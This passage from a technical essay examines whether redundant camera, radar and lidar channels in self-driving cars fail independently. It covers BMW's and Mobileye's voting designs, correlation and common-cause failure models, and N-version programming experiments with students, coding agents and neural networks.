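How much can go wrong when the channels are combined depends on what they send. If they send lists of objects, the combining software has to determine whether a camera object at 58 metres and a lidar object at 61 metres are the same pedestrian. If it treats them as different objects, each has only one vote and the car may not brake. In BMW's example, each channel checks separately whether an object is too close and sends only a braking request, which the voter counts. This avoids the matching problem, but the channels still share other parts. Whether they request braking also depends on whether the object is in the car's own lane, and the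 lane estimate comes from a camera and a map with satellite positioning. If that estimate is wrong, all three channels can detect the obstacle correctly and still not request braking. Werling and colleagues leave this uncertainty out of the example for simplicity.

BMW also uses a fused system, a "comfort channel" that merges all the sensors and does the ordinary driving. The separate channels take over if it doesn't react enough. The car gets the smoother driving of a merged system, while the safety argument relies on simpler channels that engineers can test one at a time. As Werling and colleagues describe the example, the voter can add braking but not cancel it, so some other mechanism, such as a limit on how hard the comfort channel may brake, has to keep that channel from braking hard for an object that isn't there.

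*The Safety Shell* (2023), a comparison of such architectures, describes a similar trade-off in designs where a second perception system checks the first. If the checker works alone, each of its false alarms can trigger an unnecessary switch to the backup. Linking it to the main system's picture of the road makes the car less sensitive to these false alarms, but the development of the two systems may become intertwined. Both systems can then miss the same objects.

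### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

A majority vote among three systems can settle a question with two answers, such as whether to brake, but not the position of the lane, because the systems can give three different answers. Mobileye's solution, part of the safety architecture that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua announced in November 2024, gives the three systems different roles. The *primary* produces an answer, such as where the lane runs, and the *guardian* only checks whether that answer is valid. If the guardian accepts it, the car follows the primary. Otherwise, the car follows the *fallback*, which produces its own answer.

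Mobileye shows that, for braking, using the camera as primary, the radar as guardian and the lidar as fallback is the same as taking a majority vote. If the camera and radar agree, the car does what they indicate. If they disagree, the lidar must agree with one of them, so the car follows the majority by following the lidar. For the pedestrian at night, the car brakes if any two of the three channels detect the person.

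Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz state that if each system fails independently with probability at most ε, the combination fails with a probability of order ε². There are three ways for it to fail:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it, with probability ε².
- The primary is wrong, the guardian correctly rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too, with probability ε²(1 − ε).
- The primary is right, the guardian wrongly rejects it, and the fallback is wrong, again with probability ε²(1 − ε).

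The sum is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a two-out-of-three vote. With ε = 1/1,000, the combination fails about once in 333,000 decisions.

The formula covers a single decision, but a car makes many in a row. If the primary plans to pass an obstacle on the left and the fallback on the right, both plans may be safe, but switching between them halfway could steer the car into the obstacle. The developer also has to define "valid". A guardian that accepts lane-position errors of up to half a metre will let through some harmful ones, while a limit of ten centimetres will make it reject many good answers and leave the car to the fallback. The ε in the formula therefore depends partly on the tolerance the developer chooses.

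The switching rule is simple, but the component that applies it still needs its own safety evidence. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* presents a design by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz that makes this explicit by listing a decision system as a fourth subsystem, beside the primary, monitoring and fallback systems. According to Driving Vision News, Mobileye's design feeds the road map and the objects tracked by each type of sensor into one fusion block.

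Mobileye no longer relies on redundancy for every kind of error. The same report lists four kinds, each with its own remedy. RSS covers planning errors, and conventional functional safety engineering covers broken hardware and software bugs. Engineers have to find and remove errors they can reproduce on a test track, such as failing to recognise a baby lying on the road, if the risk is unreasonable. The primary-guardian-fallback scheme is for rare errors that nobody can predict or reproduce. This division is sensible, because a reproducible error could affect all three systems every time and the multiplication would not reveal it. The division also leaves the scheme with the errors whose independence is hardest to test, since nobody can stage them.

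### Three designs and their safety arguments

Mobileye has kept its channels separate. Its *Compound AI* (2025) still lists camera, radar and lidar as independent paths, with crowdsourced maps and different AI methods as further forms of redundancy. Volkswagen's ID. Buzz AD, a robotaxi built around Mobileye's system, carries 13 cameras, nine lidars and five radars, according to Mobility Engineering's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033*. These 27 sensors make at most three channels if each channel uses one type of sensor. Mobileye can test each channel separately and multiply the failure rates, which avoids most of the test driving, but it has to show that the channels fail independently and that the fusion block works.

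Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes how Waymo combines cameras, radar and lidar to build one detailed three-dimensional model of the surroundings. In August 2025, Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai showed a conference two recordings in which lidar detected pedestrians about to step into the road before the cameras did. *Tesla LiDAR stance accelerates NHTSA investigation into FSD* (2026) reports that the car stopped or manoeuvred safely both times. Two recordings chosen by the company can't show how often this happens, but they show how a joint system can use whichever sensor detects something clearly first. Mobileye, a competitor, credits the lidar-centred approach with a long mean time between failures and objects mainly to its cost.

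Waymo's car acts on one model built from all its sensors together, so Waymo can't multiply the sensors' separate failure rates. Its statistical argument has to use data from the whole car, and its 271 million driverless miles make that argument strong for injuries. A new company with the same design but no fleet could not make the same argument.

Tesla removed radar from its American Model 3 and Model Y cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that this is safer as well as cheaper. Uber's chief executive said that a solid-state lidar now costs $500 and asked why a carmaker would leave it out, according to Teslarati. Musk replied in August 2025, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" (Electrek, 2025). He called the problem "sensor contention" and said it was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Waymo later ran driverless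 cars on freeways, and the incidents that led California to stop it in November 2026 involved no known conflict between sensors.

Musk is right that an extra sensor can make a car less safe. Under the "either" rule, a radar that often reports ghosts has this effect, as the 1,800 needless brakings show, and Tesla's own radar may have had this problem. But this is an argument against a particular sensor or rule. When two channels disagree about whether a pedestrian is there, one of them is wrong. Removing the radar ends the disagreement, but the car still makes the camera's mistakes and has lost a way to notice them. With three good channels, a vote can reduce both misses and ghosts.

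A camera-only car could still have some redundancy in its software. Mobileye uses two methods in its camera channel: one recognises vehicles by their appearance in a single image, and the other locates them by triangulation between several cameras. One method may catch the other's mistakes, but both depend on the light reaching the cameras. If the pedestrian's coat isn't visible enough in any image, neither method will detect the pedestrian.

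Tesla's statistical case therefore also has to come from driving the complete car. Its customers cover long distances with the system switched on, but they have to supervise it, and a driver who brakes in time prevents the failure that a tester wants to count. To use those miles as evidence for driverless operation, Tesla would have to work out, for each intervention, whether the car would have crashed without it.

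## How much does a small dependence cost?

Channels that use different physics probably don't always fail together, but they can't be expected to be perfectly independent. The *error correlation*, written ρ, ranges from 0 if their failures are independent to 1 if they always fail together. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be negligible in most sciences, is enough to undo most of the benefit that Mobileye expects from multiplying failure probabilities.

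### From correlation to joint failures

Suppose each of two channels fails with probability p in any given hour. If they are independent, both fail with probability p². If they always fail together, both fail with probability p. The excess over independence can therefore be at most p − p², or p(1 − p), and the correlation is the actual excess as a fraction of this maximum:

ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

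Rearranging gives the probability of a joint failure:

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Dividing this by p gives the probability that the second channel fails in an hour when the first one does, which is p + ρ(1 − p). When p is much smaller than ρ, this is very nearly ρ. A correlation of 0.01 therefore means that about one in a hundred of a channel's failures coincides with a failure of the other. Dividing by p² instead gives the dependence factor:

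c = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p ≈ 1 + ρ/p

If two channels fail independently, each can have a failure probability of √(10^−9), or 3.16 × 10^−5, per hour and still meet Shashua's target of one joint failure per billion hours. In the table, each channel keeps that failure probability and only the correlation between their failures changes.

| ρ | Failures of one channel that the other shares | c | Joint failures per hour | Average time between joint failures |
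|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 | 1.0 × 10^−9 | 1 billion hours |
| 0.00001 | 1 in 24,000 | 1.3 | 1.3 × 10^−9 | 760 million hours |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 7,600 | 4.2 | 4.2 × 10^−9 | 240 million hours |
| 0.001 | 1 in 970 | 33 | 3.3 × 10^−8 | 31 million hours |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 317 | 3.2 × 10^−7 | 3.2 million hours |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 3,160 | 3.2 × 10^−6 | 316,000 hours |
| 1 | all | 31,600 | 3.2 × 10^−5 | 31,600 hours |

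Joint failures are twice as likely as independence predicts when the correlation ρ equals p, here about 0.00003. A correlation of 0.001 would make them 33 times as likely as independence predicts, though in ordinary language it would still fit Mobileye's phrase "almost fully independent".

Once ρ is much larger than p, the joint failure probability is roughly ρp, so making each channel ten times more reliable makes the car only ten times safer instead of a hundred times. The dependence factor c also grows as the channels improve. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treated c as a constant in their proof, but a developer who measures a small c on mediocre channels can't assume it will stay small for better ones. With a correlation of 0.01 between each pair, their three-channel design allows each channel only one miss and one ghost per 60 million hours, instead of one of each per 77,000 hours if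 the channels were independent.

A low correlation can be even more misleading when the channels have different failure probabilities, because ρ then cannot reach 1. If one channel fails with probability 10^−5 and the other with probability 10^−3, the largest possible correlation is about 0.1. At that value, every failure of the better channel coincides with a failure of the worse one, so adding the worse channel prevents no misses.

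### Three sensors and a majority vote

In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (2017), Berk, Kroll and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and Audi calculated how correlated errors affect a majority vote among three identical lidars or radars. They assumed that each sensor makes one safety-relevant error per ten million hours (10^−7 per hour) and measures its surroundings every 0.05 seconds. Perception fails when at least two of the three sensors err in the same measurement cycle.

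An hour contains 72,000 cycles, so each sensor errs in a given cycle with probability p = 1.4 × 10^−12. If the errors are independent, the vote fails with probability 3p² per cycle, or 4.2 × 10^−19 per hour. The average wait for a failure would be about 20,000 times the age of the universe.

To add dependence, Berk and colleagues use the *beta-binomial* model, in which some moments are harder than others for every sensor at once. As a simple example, suppose that one hour in 1,000 is hard for both of two channels. Each channel has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a hard hour and a 1 in 46,000 chance in any other hour, so on average it fails once in 31,600 hours, as in the table above. The channels fail independently of each other within the hard hours and within the other hours. Over all hours, however, they fail together once in ten million hours, instead of once in a billion as they would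 if fully independent, because almost all joint failures happen in the hard hours.

The beta-binomial model replaces the two levels with a continuous range. For each cycle, it draws one error probability from a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1, and every sensor then errs independently with that probability. The distribution has a mean of p, and its two parameters are p(1 − ρ)/ρ and (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. As ρ approaches 0, the draws cluster around p and all cycles become equally hard. As ρ approaches 1, nearly every draw is close to 0 and a few are close to 1, so the sensors err all together or not at all. When p is much smaller than ρ, the model simplifies to:

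P(exactly two of three err) ≈ 3pρ(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

P(all three err) ≈ 2pρ²/(1 + ρ)

If each sensor errs λ times an hour, the vote fails about λρ(3 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) times an hour, which is close to 3ρλ for small ρ. The full beta-binomial formula causes numerical problems at very small correlations, so Berk and colleagues use Gupta and Tao's model of correlated errors instead when ρ is below 0.01.

A correlation of 0.00001 raises the failure rate of the vote to about 3 × 10^−12 per hour, roughly seven million times the rate for independent sensors. Berk and colleagues rightly present this as a warning against assuming independence lightly, but the factor of seven million exaggerates the practical harm, since one failure in 300 billion hours is still far better than any car needs. The factor is so large because the rate under independence is extremely low. That rate is 3λ²t per hour, where t is the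 length of a measurement cycle in hours, so sensors that measured ten times as often, with the same hourly error rate, would appear to make the vote ten times safer. The correlated rate, 3ρλ, does not depend directly on cycle length, although ρ may differ between short and long cycles.

Berk and colleagues also calculated how much testing each sensor needs if the whole system may fail only once in ten million hours. They use a Bayesian version of the zero-failure rule, with a prior meant to express ignorance of the error rate. The number of error-free hours needed for a 95% probability that the sensor meets its target is 1.92 divided by the target rate, instead of 3 divided by it. They call this prior conservative, though it shortens the test by more than a third.

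| ρ | Errors allowed for each sensor | Error-free testing needed for each sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | one per 20 hours | 40 hours |
| 0.0001 | one per 3,000 hours | up to 5,900 hours |
| 0.001 | one per 30,000 hours | 58,000 hours |
| 0.01 | one per 300,000 hours | 570,000 hours |
| 0.1 | one per 2.6 million hours | 5.1 million hours |
| 1 | one per 10 million hours | 19.2 million hours |

The testing times for correlations of 0, 0.0001 and 1 come from Berk and colleagues, and the other three follow from the formula above. At a correlation of 0.01, redundancy still cuts the testing to about a thirtieth of what a single sensor needs. But a developer who assumed independence would stop after 40 hours, even though the sensors require 14,000 times as much testing.

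These figures come from a simplified, synthetic example. It uses a plain vote, which real cars seldom do, and Berk and colleagues expect modern fusion software to do better. They also combine misses, ghosts, wrong positions and wrong labels into a single error rate, so a miss by one sensor and a ghost from another in the same cycle count as a joint failure even if the two errors are unrelated. Both simplifications probably make the results too pessimistic.

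Other choices may make the results too optimistic. Berk and colleagues give every pair of sensors the same correlation, which they vary but don't measure. A very low correlation is least plausible for the case they analyse, three identical sensors with the same physical weaknesses. They account for weather by dividing the test hours in proportion to a region's sun, rain, snow and cloud. This gives the right average error rate for each sensor, but the average doesn't show whether the sensors' error rates rise at the same time.

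A follow-up by the same group, *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), set a stricter target of one failure per billion hours. It found that three independent sensors with a two-out-of-three vote can meet this target even if each sensor errs about once in 650 hours. Showing that a sensor is this reliable takes roughly 1,000 hours of testing, compared with two billion for the whole system. The group concedes that independence is questionable, but expects radar, camera and lidar to be only weakly dependent, which would still reduce the testing considerably.

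Even the reduced amount of testing can be too much. With a correlation of 0.01, the beta-binomial formula allows each sensor one error per 30 million hours. Showing that a sensor meets this rate takes 57 million hours of testing, which is about a thirty-fifth of two billion hours but still far too much to drive and check against a reference truth.

Berk and colleagues also point out that a sensor may be systematically weak for long periods, such as a camera at night or a lidar with a dirty cover. They suggest switching off automated driving at such times, adding lighting or cleaning, or adjusting the calculation, for example by assuming three working sensors for 80% of the time and two for the rest. If the vote still requires two detections when only two sensors work, the system misses the hazard whenever either sensor does. With one error per 650 hours for each sensor, the 20% of the time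 with two sensors would alone produce a miss about every 1,600 hours, compared with a target of one every billion hours.

### What happens to the labelled frames

The number of labelled frames needed depends on correlation in the same way. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that a system of two networks fails with a probability of about p² + ρp. If the networks are independent, the low estimate falls from 1.5 trillion frames to 52 million, a factor of about 28,700. That total already allows for a separate test set and a stricter confidence level for each network, so that both results hold together with 95% confidence. At the lowest labelling price, the cost would fall from 1.16 trillion euros to about 40 million euros.

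At a correlation of 0.01, the p² term becomes negligible, and the system fails about a hundredth as often as each network. This reduces the number of frames needed only 100-fold, to 15 billion. The separate test sets and stricter confidence level raise that to 36.9 billion, at a cost of about 29 billion euros. With both adjustments included, a correlation of 0.01 reduces the number of frames by a factor of 41, compared with 28,700 under independence.

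The factor of 28,700 also depends on the choice of unit. It comes from multiplying failure probabilities per kilometre. Multiplying them per frame, at one frame every ten metres, would give a factor of 287,000 and a requirement of only 5.2 million frames for the same networks. The 100-fold saving at a given correlation does not depend on the unit in this way, because it is 1/ρ.

A third network would help more. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that 1.5 million frames are required with three independent networks. With correlations of 0.01, they find a 1,000-fold reduction, to 1.5 billion frames before corrections and 5.04 billion after. Their own correction formula gives about 6.1 billion instead of 5.04 billion, and they seem to have swapped the correction factors for their best and worst cases. Either corrected figure is thousands of times the requirement for independent networks.

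Gottschalk and colleagues write that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature. The correlations they measured between neural networks were at least ten times as high (*Do separately built programs and networks make different mistakes?*). Proving that a correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly (*Can independence itself be proved by driving?*).

### The ceiling on redundancy

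Engineers in other industries have long had to account for redundant parts that fail together. They speak of a *common cause* when one event, condition or defect makes several parts fail. The usual way to include common causes in a calculation is the *beta-factor model*, which Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU, calls the most commonly used model of its kind. It splits the failure rate λ of each part into an independent rate and a common-cause rate:

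λ = λ_independent + λ_common, with β = λ_common/λ

The beta factor β is thus the share of a part's failures that have a common cause, and the model assumes that each common cause disables all the redundant parts at once. For two channels with a small failure probability p per encounter with a hazard, the probability that both fail is

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

For two equal channels, β is therefore nearly the same as ρ. Additional channels shrink only the second term. If p is 1 in 1,000 and β is 10%, one channel misses 1,000 hazards in a million, two channels both miss about 101, and three all miss about 100. Redundancy can't reduce the car's failure rate by more than a factor of 1/β, however many channels it has. That limit is 10 for a β of 10% and 100 for a β of 1%.

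In the NASA conference paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) says that common-cause failures usually make up one tenth of all failures. He concludes that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little reliability. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives sensors a beta factor between 1% and 10%, chosen with a checklist (*What can design analysis and safety standards establish?*).

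The assumption that a common cause disables every channel is crude, and it matters a great deal with three channels, because the correlation between each pair does not determine how often the third fails when the other two have failed. The three models in this section differ widely in that rate, even when the correlation between each pair is 0.01. The table applies them to a car that misses a hazard only if all three channels miss it.

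| Model, with a correlation of 0.01 between each pair | Chance that the third channel fails once two have | Reduction in misses compared with one channel |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial | about 2% | 5,000-fold |
| Gottschalk and colleagues | 10% | 1,000-fold |
| Beta-factor | nearly 100% | 100-fold |

Berk and colleagues acknowledge that the beta-binomial model can't represent some extreme forms of dependence. The beta-factor model better describes one such case, a failure of the power supply to all three sensors. For a two-out-of-three vote, however, the beta-binomial model is more pessimistic because it predicts many failures of just two sensors. In that model, the vote fails at about 3ρ times the rate of a single sensor, compared with β times in the beta-factor model. A developer who knows only the correlations between pairs of sensors would have to consider both models.

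A low beta factor does not by itself show that a system is safe. Suppose a channel has 100 failures in a test, one of them shared with the other channel, so that β is 1%. If the developer then fixes 90 of the failures that affect only this channel, β rises to 10%, although the car is no less safe. Rausand points out that analysts commonly keep the total failure rate λ fixed when they lower β to reflect better protection against common causes, so the protection appears to make independent failures more frequent.

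The nuclear industry has measured how often redundant equipment fails together. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates based on records from American nuclear power plants between 2006 and 2020. For one type of failure in pairs of motor-driven pumps, 1.07% of failure events disabled both pumps. Each of these events involves two pump failures, so about 2.1% of individual pump failures were shared. Adding a second pump therefore makes losing all pumps at most about 47 times less likely than with one pump. Among events with environmental causes, such as debris or extreme temperatures, 3.47% disabled both pumps, which lowers that limit to about 15 times.

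Cameras and radars are less alike than two pumps, so they should share fewer failures, which is why Jones recommends using different technologies. But many perception failures come from the surroundings, and pump failures with environmental causes were the most likely to disable both pumps. Although the pump figures can't supply a value of β for a car, they show that even carefully maintained safety equipment had a shared fraction of a few percent, which is hundreds of times the value of ρ at which joint failures double in Shashua's example.

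The effect of a shared fraction of this size depends on the target. The next table applies the two-channel formula to three targets from Mobileye's versions of the argument: Weast's estimate for human drivers, the figure he claimed for two channels, and Shashua's figure of a billion hours.

| Target for the car: one joint failure per | Hours between failures needed for each channel, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 |
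|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 hours | 224 | 585 | 5,000 |
| 100 million hours | 10,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| 1 billion hours | 31,600 | 10 million | 100 million |

For the lowest target, a correlation of 0.01 makes each channel's requirement only 2.6 times as strict, because channels that fail every few hundred hours would often fail together by chance anyway. For the highest target, it makes the requirement more than 300 times as strict. Each channel would then have to run for 30 million hours without a failure to meet the zero-failure rule, or 900 million miles at 30 miles per hour. That is a hundredth of the 90 billion miles needed to test the whole car, but more than three times as far as Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver.

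## Do separately built programs and networks make different mistakes?

Software engineers tried the multiplication argument decades before Mobileye applied it to sensors. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority result. If the versions fail independently, even fairly unreliable ones make a very reliable system. One proposal was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. But teams that work separately can still write programs that fail on the same inputs.

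### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why this is what we should normally expect. They gave every input x a *difficulty*, θ(x), which is the proportion of all the programs that teams might write for the task that would fail on x. (Their own name for it is the intensity of coincident errors.)

Suppose two teams develop programs entirely separately. On a particular input x, each program fails with probability θ(x), independently of the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Nobody knows which input will come next, so the probability of a joint failure in use is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. With E for this average:

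P(one program fails) = E[θ]

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term of the last expression is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. When it is positive, the programs fail together more often than they would if they were independent. If the first program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the second program is more likely to fail too. The beta-binomial model of sensor errors uses the same reasoning, but with difficulty varying between moments in time instead of between inputs.

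Suppose that 99% of a car's encounters with pedestrians are easy and 1% are hard. A channel misses one easy pedestrian in 10,000 and one hard pedestrian in ten, or about 1,100 per million overall. Two such channels both miss about 100 pedestrians per million, because in the hard scenes both miss with probability 0.1 × 0.1. This is 83 times the 1.2 per million that they would both miss if their failures were independent. The error correlation ρ is 0.09, even though the channels have no part in common and neither team copied from the other.

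Failures can be rare without being independent. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies across inputs, so they invented a plausible distribution in which an average program fails on two inputs in 10,000 and no more than a tenth of all programs fail on any one input. Under this distribution, a majority vote among five programs reduces failures about a hundredfold, whereas independence predicts a reduction of more than 100,000-fold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with five if failures were independent. On very hard inputs, voting can make failure more likely. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority of three fails on it 65% of the time.

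These results are averages over all the pairs or groups of programs that teams might produce. A particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs, but a developer can't conclude that just because separate teams wrote them.

### When two methods find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same kind of development, so that the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If methods A and B have their own difficulties, θ_A and θ_B, the probability of a joint failure becomes

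P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. A negative covariance makes joint failures rarer than they would be if the two methods failed independently, which is the best theoretical argument for diverse sensors, such as a camera and a radar.

The next table uses the same numbers as the pedestrian example, in which 1% of encounters are hard for the camera channel and 1% for the radar channel. Only the overlap between these two sets of encounters changes.

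| Share of the camera's hard encounters that are also hard for the radar | Joint misses per million encounters | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83 times as many |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 8 times as many |
| 1 in 100 | 1.2 | the same |
| None | 0.2 | about a sixth as many |

The camera and radar miss together as rarely as independence predicts only if the camera's hard scenes are no harder than average for the radar. If the sensors share one in ten of their hard scenes, joint misses are still eight times as common as independence predicts. A developer therefore has to know how often conditions that affect both sensors occur (*What makes cameras, radar and lidar fail at the same time?*). A list of conditions that affect one sensor and spare the other is not enough.

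Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed these models in *Modelling software design diversity* and saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. They argue that using different instruments to measure the same thing makes the hardware less likely to fail together, but that a developer needs separate evidence to claim the same for design faults in the software that processes the measurements. They still see a benefit in diversity, because if two methods are equally good, one program from each should on average make a better pair than two from the same method.

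Littlewood and colleagues note, however, that a majority vote among three diverse programs can be worse than a vote among three identical ones. Suppose three kinds of scene each make up 1% of encounters, and each kind causes a different two of the three channels to fail. Every channel then fails in 2% of encounters, but the vote fails in 3%. With three identical channels that each failed in 2% of encounters, the vote would fail in only 2%. The example is contrived, but it shows why a three-channel design needs evidence about how often each of the three pairs fails together.

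Keeping teams apart can also let mistakes in the requirements go unnoticed. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because separation would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch these mistakes. Airbus, by contrast, used deliberately different development methods for the A320's flight-control software.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

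Knight and Leveson described the best-known test of the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* in 1986. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all in Pascal from the same specification. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program.

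Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The gap between 1,255 and 126 is 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence at their chosen 99% confidence level.

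In their published counts, the average pair of programs failed together on 13 inputs, 36 times the 0.36 that independence predicts. Programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on each of them too.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. Some students checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle they form is zero, and forgot that it can also be 180 degrees. Four students compared cosines instead of angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped make less ambiguous.

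Voting still helped. Based on the counts of shared failures, a majority vote among three of the programs would fail on average about 37 times per million inputs, compared with 702 for a single program, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs failed independently, the vote would fail only about once per million inputs, a 640-fold improvement. These figures are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some of the three-program votes were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

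Knight and Leveson wrote that their result might not extend to other programs. Most of their programmers had little professional experience, the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and the experiment covered only one task.

### The dispute that followed

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a pioneer of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected to the experiment for several years, arguing that it measured careless classroom programming and not their method. In their view, 200 acceptance tests were far too few, the task was too small to allow much diversity, and a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment with six programs in six languages, where only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

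In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson mainly argue that counting identical faults does not test independence. Two different faults, in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs, can cause failures on the same input, and a voter compares only outputs. The UCLA group had not published a test of whether failures coincided. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ than the students in Virginia and Irvine had. A group led by Eckhardt at NASA had tested 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence.

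The reply is convincing about independence but less conclusive about whether better testing would have removed the shared faults, because the evidence is mixed. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes a system test of 20 equivalent programs and reports 61 distinct faults, only seven of which appeared in similar form in several programs. Most of these seven were trivial and easy to detect with proper testing, and the two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. However, Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together.

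A compiler or a test will often catch one programmer's slip, such as a wrong variable name. But if many programmers share a misconception, the people who write the tests are likely to share it too, and their tests may miss the faults it causes. Testing may therefore remove individual faults faster than shared ones, which would raise the proportion of shared failures as the programs improve.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

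In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, using models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200-test screen. On a million random inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The excess is smaller than among the students' programs, but it is still 29 standard deviations.

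The AI systems wrote more reliable programs than the students, averaging 387 failures per million inputs instead of 702. But voting among three programs reduced the AI systems' average only threefold, to 131, while the students' average fell to about 37. The average of 131 is misleading on its own, because about two thirds of the 17,296 possible trios never failed, while the rest failed about 416 times on average, slightly more often than an average single program. Voting is of little use when two of the three programs have the same fault, and a developer can't tell from the models' names which trios have this problem.

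Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. They also list overlapping training data and related models as possible reasons for shared failures. Despite the correlation, they consider N-version programming worthwhile because AI systems have made extra versions so cheap to produce. It does seem a good way to improve reliability, but that doesn't justify calculating the reliability by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities.

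### Networks trained on different data

Perception networks learn what a pedestrian looks like from labelled examples, without an exact specification, so a gap or mistake in the examples can affect every network trained on them. Gottschalk and colleagues tested how much separate training helps. Their estimate of labelled frames depends on the networks being independent.

They trained pairs of small networks either to recognise handwritten letters or to sort small photographs into ten classes. The two networks in a pair could share or differ in their training data, architecture and method of setting the initial weights. With the same data, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for photographs. With different data, it fell to 0.57 or 0.58 for letters and 0.65 or 0.66 for photographs. Changing the architecture or the method of setting the initial weights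 made almost no difference, but the architectures differed only by one added layer, so this result provides little evidence about radically different designs.

With different data, each network misread about 10% of the letters, and the correlation between their errors was 0.58, which is very high. When one network was wrong, the other was also wrong 62% of the time, compared with about 10% if their errors were independent.

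Even the reduction from separate data may not be entirely due to the data, because the networks trained on different data were also less accurate, at 66% instead of 72% on the photographs. Gottschalk and colleagues write that they trained every network on half the data to keep the comparison fair. That should have made the accuracies about equal, and they do not explain the difference.

If difficulty alone caused the correlation, it should disappear among inputs of equal difficulty. Gottschalk and his co-authors used the networks' uncertainty as an approximate measure of difficulty and sorted the inputs by it into eight groups. In the most uncertain group, the correlation fell to about 0.25, which was still too high for independence. In the most confident groups, it was 0.98 or more for letters, even with different data. When one network was wrong in these groups, the other almost always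 was too. Mislabelled letters, or letters that look exactly like others, would produce this pattern, though the experiment does not establish the cause. Such joint failures would be especially dangerous in a car, because neither the networks' confidence nor a disagreement between them would reveal the error.

The researchers then tried to make the networks fail independently by adding a penalty that discouraged one from giving the same wrong answer as the other. As they increased the weight of the penalty, the correlation on letters fell below 0.3, but average accuracy dropped from 91% to about 72%. The loss of accuracy outweighed the gain in independence. Even if two networks with 72% accuracy failed independently, both would fail on about 8% of letters (0.28²), while the original pair, with 91% accuracy and a correlation of 0.71, fails together on less than 7%. A mild penalty worked better,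 lowering the correlation to about 0.5 and raising the accuracy of the combined pair by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%.

Adding more networks also helped less than expected. Five networks, each about 91% accurate, were all wrong on about one letter in 25. If their errors were independent, this would happen on fewer than one letter in 100,000.

In the experiment closest to using several sensors, five networks each saw a flat projection of a three-dimensional model of a handwritten digit, taken from a different angle. The mean correlation between networks was about 0.25, much lower than for networks that saw the same image. Each network alone classified 70% to 82% of the digits correctly. All five failed on only about 3%, but this was still roughly thirty times the share that independence predicts. Training the networks for independence brought no further benefit.

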